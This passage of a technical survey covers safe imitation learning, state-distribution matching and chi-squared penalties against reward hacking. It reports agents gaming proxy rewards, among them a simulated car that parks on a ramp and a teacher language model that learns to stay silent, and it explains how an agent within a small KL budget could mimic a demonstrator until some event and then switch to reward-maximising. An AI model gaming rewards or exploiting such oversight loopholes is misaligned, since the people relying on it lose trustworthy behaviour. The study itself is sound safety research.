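Wave strengths add up, so negative demonstrations are easy to include, at least in principle. A designer can average the φ_k of the good demonstrations and subtract a multiple of those of the bad ones. The resulting target is negative where the bad runs dominate, and a real path comes closest to matching it there by staying away. Because the measure uses squared differences instead of logarithms, it stays finite at places the bad runs never visited, but this also means that no finite target can forbid a place absolutely.

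The weights make small hazards hard to capture. In the plane, with the usual choice Λ_k = (1 + |k|²)^(−3/2), a mismatch in a wave of frequency 10 counts about 1/360 as much as an equal mismatch in a wave of frequency 1. Describing a narrow region such as the edge of a staircase requires high-frequency waves, so the measure is nearly the same whether the robot stays just short of the edge or goes over it.

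The approach is still in use. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review and tutorial, lists a 2025 successor that learns from human corrections. *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations* (2026) builds on this work.

### Wrong labels and missing dangers

In theory, SafeDICE still works when some of the bad examples are actually good runs. In the robot example, if a fifth of the "careless" runs were really careful, the labelled row would become 38%, 22% and 40%. The smallest ratio would then be 0.25, and subtracting that share would again give 70%, 30% and 0%. Methods that learn a cost are more vulnerable to such mislabelling. When Burnwal and colleagues replaced 20% of OSIL's bad runs on Circle with ordinary unlabelled ones, OSIL still beat the baselines, but its performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose to 50%. Hoang and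 colleagues list the need for well-labelled data as a limitation of ContraDICE.

Dangers that appear in none of the bad examples are harder to avoid. Suppose the careless robots also spend 4% of the unlabelled time scraping along a glass door, but none of the labelled runs shows this. Subtraction removes none of that time, and dividing by 0.8 raises its share to 5%. ContraDICE can make the problem worse, because it can give a rare state that the bad runs happen to miss a higher target density than the main part of the task. With α = 0.5, for example, a state with good density 0.01 and bad density 10⁻⁶ gets 40 times the target density of a state with good density 0.5 and bad density 0.1.

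A learned cost has to be extrapolated to states that the bad runs don't cover. OSIL's results on Circle gradually worsened as Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 5. They warn that the agent may fail to avoid important undesirable behaviours that are missing from the data. When they used bad runs with both high cost and low reward, none of the tested methods learned a safe policy on Circle or Goal. There are many ways to fail at a task, and a small set of such runs leaves out most of the dangerous ones.

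*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) resolves the ambiguity of a gap in the opposite direction, by treating any gap in the safe demonstrations as off limits, whether it is dangerous or merely unvisited. The method uses demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, others that perform well but may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled set. It matches the high-performing behaviour while staying within the support of the safe demonstrations, meaning the state-action pairs that safe behaviour can produce. Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets this constraint exactly never visits the unsafe region.

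The robot also loses harmless behaviour that the safe experts never showed. The method works only if some policy can stay within the overlap of the two kinds of demonstration. In practice, a discriminator has to estimate the support, and training applies the constraint through a multiplier λ, which weights pairs inside the support e^λ times more heavily. A finite λ leaves some weight on pairs outside the support, so the guarantee does not automatically hold for the trained policy.

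A policy can also have a low average cost but some bad episodes. On Button, SafeMIL's average cost was about 10 points below the reference policy's, but in the worst fifth of its runs the cost was 97 points above it. The examples of good behaviour contained violations too. In the SafeMIL tests, the preferred runs had average costs between 9.9 and 16.5 per episode, so even a policy that imitated them perfectly would have kept breaking the safety rules.

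## State matching as one part of a safe imitation system

State matching can be all or part of an imitation system's training objective. If it is the whole objective, the agent's only goal is to reproduce the target distribution. Engineers can also use state matching to learn a reward once and then add that reward to the one for a new task. Or they can train the agent on a task reward and penalise it more the further its state distribution moves from that of a policy people already trust.

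### Three roles

| Role | What it needs | What it offers | What engineers must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objective | a target distribution, plus a simulator or recordings | no task reward for the agent to exploit | information about order and actions, an exact ban on unsafe states, tests of single episodes |
| Learned reward | expert states or a target density, used once | a fixed reward for new tasks or bodies | a weight against the task reward, hard limits, checks on states outside the demonstrations |
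| Leash | samples from a trusted policy, plus a task reward | the chance to do better than the trusted policy | evidence that the trusted policy is safe, and a suitable penalty strength |

An agent that only matches a distribution has no reason to improve on its demonstrations. A learned reward such as f-IRL's, which transferred at least partly to a damaged robot, can be combined with a task reward, but someone has to choose the weights. For a soft-optimal policy at temperature 1, ten extra points of task reward make a trajectory about 22,000 times as likely, so a large task reward easily outweighs the learned one. The shaping term that Sikchi and colleagues used avoids this conflict, but since it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it cannot make an unsafe task reward safe.

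A system can also use one policy for the task and another for state matching. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) studies agents that have to practise without anyone resetting the environment between attempts. A forward policy tries the task, and a backward policy then returns the agent to states like those in a few demonstrations, using a discriminator to match their distribution. On the hardest of three benchmark tasks, this raised the success rate by more than 40%, while all the other methods failed completely. The backward policy keeps practice close to familiar states, but nothing limits where the forward policy goes, so the method speeds up learning but does not ensure safety.

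### A leash against reward hacking

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained simulated cars that merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. The true goal was a short commute for everyone, but the training reward was the average speed of all cars. The agent learned to stop its car on the ramp permanently. This let highway traffic move freely and raised the average speed, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never arrived.

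Speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as humans do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a trusted "base policy" visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Their main theorem uses discounted state-action distributions, d_π for the agent and d_base for the base policy. It measures the distance between them by the chi-squared divergence, another f-divergence:

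χ²(d_π || d_base) = Σ d_π(s, a)² / d_base(s, a) − 1

If the agent never visits a pair that the base policy never visits, then

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²(d_π || d_base))]

Each gain is the agent's average reward minus the base policy's, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. When both rewards depend only on the state, the theorem also holds for state distributions.

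This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). Up to a constant, the base policy scores zero on this objective, so the best policy scores at least zero and cannot earn less true reward than the base policy. The designer does not know r, because it depends on the unknown true reward, but setting λ = σ_proxy keeps this guarantee for every positive r.

The theorem covers only average true reward, so it doesn't replace a limit on time in an unsafe region.

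### Why not penalise action choices?

Developers of language models already keep a new model close to the one from which training started, usually by penalising the KL divergence between the two models' choices. For other agents, however, a slight change in action choices can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show two policies that give similar insulin doses at each step but leave the patient with very different glucose levels.

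The paper proves the point with a four-state example. Two of the states matter here, a good one and a bad one that the agent can never leave. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.5 in the paper's formulas, the base policy moves from the good state to the bad one with a probability of 1% per step, and it splits its time in these two states evenly. Another policy makes the move with a probability of 2% per step, and its split is one third in the good state and two thirds in the bad one.

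The proxy reward is higher in the bad state and the true reward is higher in the good state. The rewards agree in the other two states, which keeps the overall correlation at 0.5. The second policy gains 0.083 in proxy reward and loses 0.083 in true reward. The average KL divergence between the action choices is only 0.0003, so a designer would have to multiply it by about 250 to cancel the proxy gain. The chi-squared penalty is about 0.14 at the theorem's λ, which outweighs the proxy gain.

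Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on any f-divergence between action choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The proof fixes the penalty first, then constructs an environment with a horizon long enough that the penalty fails. It also averages the divergence over steps. Summing the discounted action KLs instead gives 0.033 in the example, which is larger than the KL between the state-action distributions, 0.014, and the sum can never be smaller than that KL. The theorem therefore rules out a fixed penalty that works for every horizon, but not one that grows with the horizon. Poor scaling cannot be the whole problem, though, because in their experiments they tuned the action penalty for each environment and it still failed in two of them.

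### What the chi-squared penalty changes

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's density to the base policy's, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. This difference matters most for states the base policy rarely visits.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training a language model on a reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to matching a target distribution, in which the original model's probabilities are multiplied by an exponential of the reward. The same algebra works for states. Maximising the average reward minus λ KL(ρ_π || p_base) is reverse-KL matching of

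p*(s) ∝ p_base(s) exp(R(s)/λ)

A KL leash is therefore state matching with a target that the task reward has distorted. Suppose the base policy spends a millionth of its time in some state, and the proxy reward there is 20λ higher than everywhere else. If the agent can divide its time freely, the distorted target assigns 99.8% of its time to that state.

With the penalty λ√χ², raising the state's share by a small amount x adds 20λx to the reward and about 1,000λx to the penalty, so the agent leaves the share at a millionth.

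Chi-squared also gives a better bound on time in an unsafe region U. If the base policy spends a share ε there, the agent's share is at most about ε + √(ε χ²). For ε = 10⁻⁶ and χ² = 0.02, this is 0.014%, or an episode risk of at most 1.4% over 100 steps, compared with 29% for a reverse KL of 0.02. (A chi-squared divergence of 0.02 is also harder to achieve than a KL of 0.02.)

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a discriminator, much as GAIL does, and subtract the resulting penalty from the proxy reward. They clip the estimated penalty because it can become very large, and training broke down with numerical errors when they removed the clipping. The clipped penalty therefore cannot completely forbid any state.

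### Results in five environments

Besides the traffic and glucose simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues tested three more environments. One agent chose lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy reward that left out the political consequences. Another watered tomatoes in a small grid, where standing in a sprinkler made all the plants look watered. The third was a chatbot trained with a small reward model as the proxy, and a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward.

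The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each kind of penalty, it uses the strength that gave the best result.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on state-action pairs | χ² on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −2.18 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −10.68 |
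| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −54.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 9.07 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking every time. The action penalty hardly changed the results for the pandemic and glucose, while the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs improved on the base policy in all five environments. On glucose it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic. Penalising states alone worked better still in the pandemic. In traffic, however, it did worse than the action penalty and barely beat the base policy, so leaving out the actions is not always safe.

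These figures overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength, λ, requires the true reward. The choice matters a great deal in traffic. With half the best λ, the median was still good, but the standard deviation between runs rose to about 30,000, so at least one run must have gone badly. With a quarter of the best λ, the median fell to −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty.

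A designer who cannot observe the true reward could use the cautious setting λ = σ_proxy. With the penalty on state-action pairs, this setting beat the base policy in the traffic and tomato environments and roughly equalled it in the pandemic environment. In the glucose environment it scored −113,300, well below the base policy's −72,600. The theorem rules out such a result when the divergences are exact and the policy is perfectly optimised. The glucose result shows that this guarantee can fail when both are approximate.

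For the chatbot, chi-squared's main advantage over KL was consistency. With another language model as judge, the five chi-squared runs won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons against the starting model. The KL runs had a similar median, 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%.

Here the chi-squared penalty applied to the model's answers, because action and state-action divergences are the same when a model gives one answer to one prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL versions also agree token by token if the state is all the text so far and the discounted action KLs are summed. They expect the two divergences to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. However, random replies from a user or a tool cancel out of the calculation if the state contains the whole transcript, so the two differ only when the state is less complete, such as the contents of a file system.

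### When the trusted policy is an imitator

The base policy is often learned by imitation. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic tests, Laidlaw and colleagues trained it by behavioural cloning. Their guarantee is relative to this clone, not to the drivers, controllers or governments that the clone copied.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that closeness to an imitator may not keep a capable agent safe. Part of the problem is that a trusted policy and an agent can each have a small KL divergence to the imitator while the agent's KL to the trusted policy is large. Suppose a trusted robot never uses the stairs, but an imitator with limited data spends 0.1% of its time on them. The KL from the trusted robot to the imitator is only 0.001. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, the KL from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the KL from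 the agent to the trusted robot is infinite.

Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Take any explanation of the demonstrations, and some event that has not happened yet.
2. Add an instruction to behave the same way until the event and then switch to maximising the reward.
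3. The new program is longer by some number of bits Δ, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ.
4. Both programs have predicted the demonstrations equally well, so no amount of data from before the event can separate them.

When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore still give some weight to the switch. An agent can make the switch with certainty, which adds about Δ bits to the KL divergence once, and then behave in ways the demonstrator never would. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

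They also trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The base policy was Mixtral, an openly available language model, and the agent could use at most 10 or 20 nats of KL per conversation (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent shifted toward the same behaviour with moderate success.

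With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something the base model would do in only one of about 22,000 conversations, even though the budget averages less than 0.04 nats per token over a 256-token transcript. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would contain such a teacher. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

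The experiment used a handful of runs and excluded one 10-nat run that had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence. The theorem also requires that the best strategy for a reward is generally simple, which the paper acknowledges the experiment does not show.

### Does the objection apply to state distributions?

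The results on the two sides use different divergences:

| Result | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee | state-action pairs, or states if the rewards ignore actions | χ² |
| Their proof against action penalties | action choices, averaged over steps | any f-divergence |
| Cohen and colleagues' theorem on new events | whole sequences of actions, given everything seen so far | KL |
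| Their teacher experiment | the agent's tokens, added up over a conversation | KL |

The example with the stairs applies to state distributions too, because it holds for any three distributions. Neither group discusses whether the theorem on new events carries over, but its argument extends to an agent that stays close to the imitator's state distribution. If the switched behaviour makes up a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's predictions, the imitator spends at least 2^−Δ times as long in each state as that behaviour would. The KL between the two state distributions is then at most Δ bits, so measuring states instead of actions does not close the loophole.

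Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence leaves much less room for rare bad behaviour. Suppose the imitator would behave badly in one run out of 22,000, and this behaviour fills the run with states that occur in no other run. An agent that always behaves this way has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator, but a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. If chi-squared is limited to 1, the agent can behave this way in at most 0.7% of runs. That is a large improvement, although the trusted person would never behave this way.

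The theorem does not cover a constraint that keeps the agent close to recorded expert states directly, without using an imitator. The discriminator still has to score states that are missing from the recordings, so a similar weakness is plausible, but nobody has proved it in this setting.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a KL limit of this imitator is also within the same limit of the demonstrator, so it cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. The same construction should work for state densities, since lowering the reference density can only raise the penalty.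 The proposed imitator requires too much computation to be practical, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it.

### Unsafe states during training

Even a perfect target distribution protects only the final policy, not the training that produces it. Online methods estimate densities from states the agent has visited, so a discriminator can detect that the agent enters unsafe states only after it has done so. If early policies enter the unsafe set U in 1% of episodes, and this phase lasts 10,000 episodes, the agent enters U in about 100 of them, however safe the final policy is.

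A low target density can attract the agent to U at first. Suppose the target density p* in U is 10⁻⁶ and the density model, having seen no visits there, estimates the agent's density q as 10⁻⁹. The pseudo-reward log p* − log q is then +6.9, so training encourages visits to U. If the target density is given by a formula, setting it to exactly zero in U avoids this, but the agent still has to learn which actions lead into U.

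In their glucose experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues trained for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, or 50 million steps in total. Training started from the base policy, which probably reduces early accidents, but nobody would run such training on a patient.

Constrained entropy maximisation (*CEM*, Yang and Spaan, 2023) trains an agent to explore by visiting states as evenly as possible while keeping the total, undiscounted safety cost of an episode below a limit. Spreading visits evenly is equivalent to matching a uniform target by reverse KL. The method estimates entropy from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, which avoids fitting a density model. It adjusts the balance between exploration and safety according to whether the policy currently meets the limit. Yang and Spaan report better safety and faster learning of later tasks.

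Because the balance responds to measured costs, the agent probably has to visit some unsafe states before the method corrects for them. The entropy estimate also rewards states far from all others, and a fallen robot may well be in such a state.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a "guide" in a controlled environment where unsafe interactions are allowed and reported. Violations are no longer allowed once the real task begins, so the guide helps choose the actions while a "student" learns the task. A penalty keeps the student's behaviour close to the guide's, and fades as the student becomes reliable. The method constrains the student during training, and it depends on the controlled environment having the same dangers as the real one.

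More recent work has improved the theory. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, describe CEM as heuristic because it has no convergence guarantee. They maximise the entropy of state-action visits under a constraint, which can be a limit on safety costs or on the KL divergence from a reference policy's visits. The second option turns the leash from a price into a limit. Their method maximises

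entropy − β × (amount by which the policy exceeds the limit)²

The policy from the last training round provably comes close to the best permitted entropy and exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen tolerance, on average. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the average over all training rounds, where safe policies can offset unsafe ones.

The tolerance cannot be zero. If each unit above the limit would add 10 units of entropy, a penalty with β = 1,000 still leaves an excess of 0.005. One of the supporting results also assumes that an episode can start in any state, including unsafe ones. The proofs cover finite environments, and Wolf and colleagues add tests on a grid and two continuous-control tasks.

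*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) maximises the entropy of the observations of a team of agents, under limits for each agent and for the whole team. It reports up to 50% fewer unsafe behaviours, with task performance that matches or exceeds that of common baselines. A reduction of that size is useful in a simulator but would leave too many accidents on most physical robots.

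Offline training, as in SMODICE, avoids new accidents during learning because no unfinished policy runs. However, the recordings have to cover the states and actions that the final policy needs, and collecting them may have involved accidents. SMODICE also limits how far the learner can move from the recorded behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that offline methods might also prevent reward hacking, though they did not test this. Without a simulator, the finished policy can only be tested by running it in the real world.
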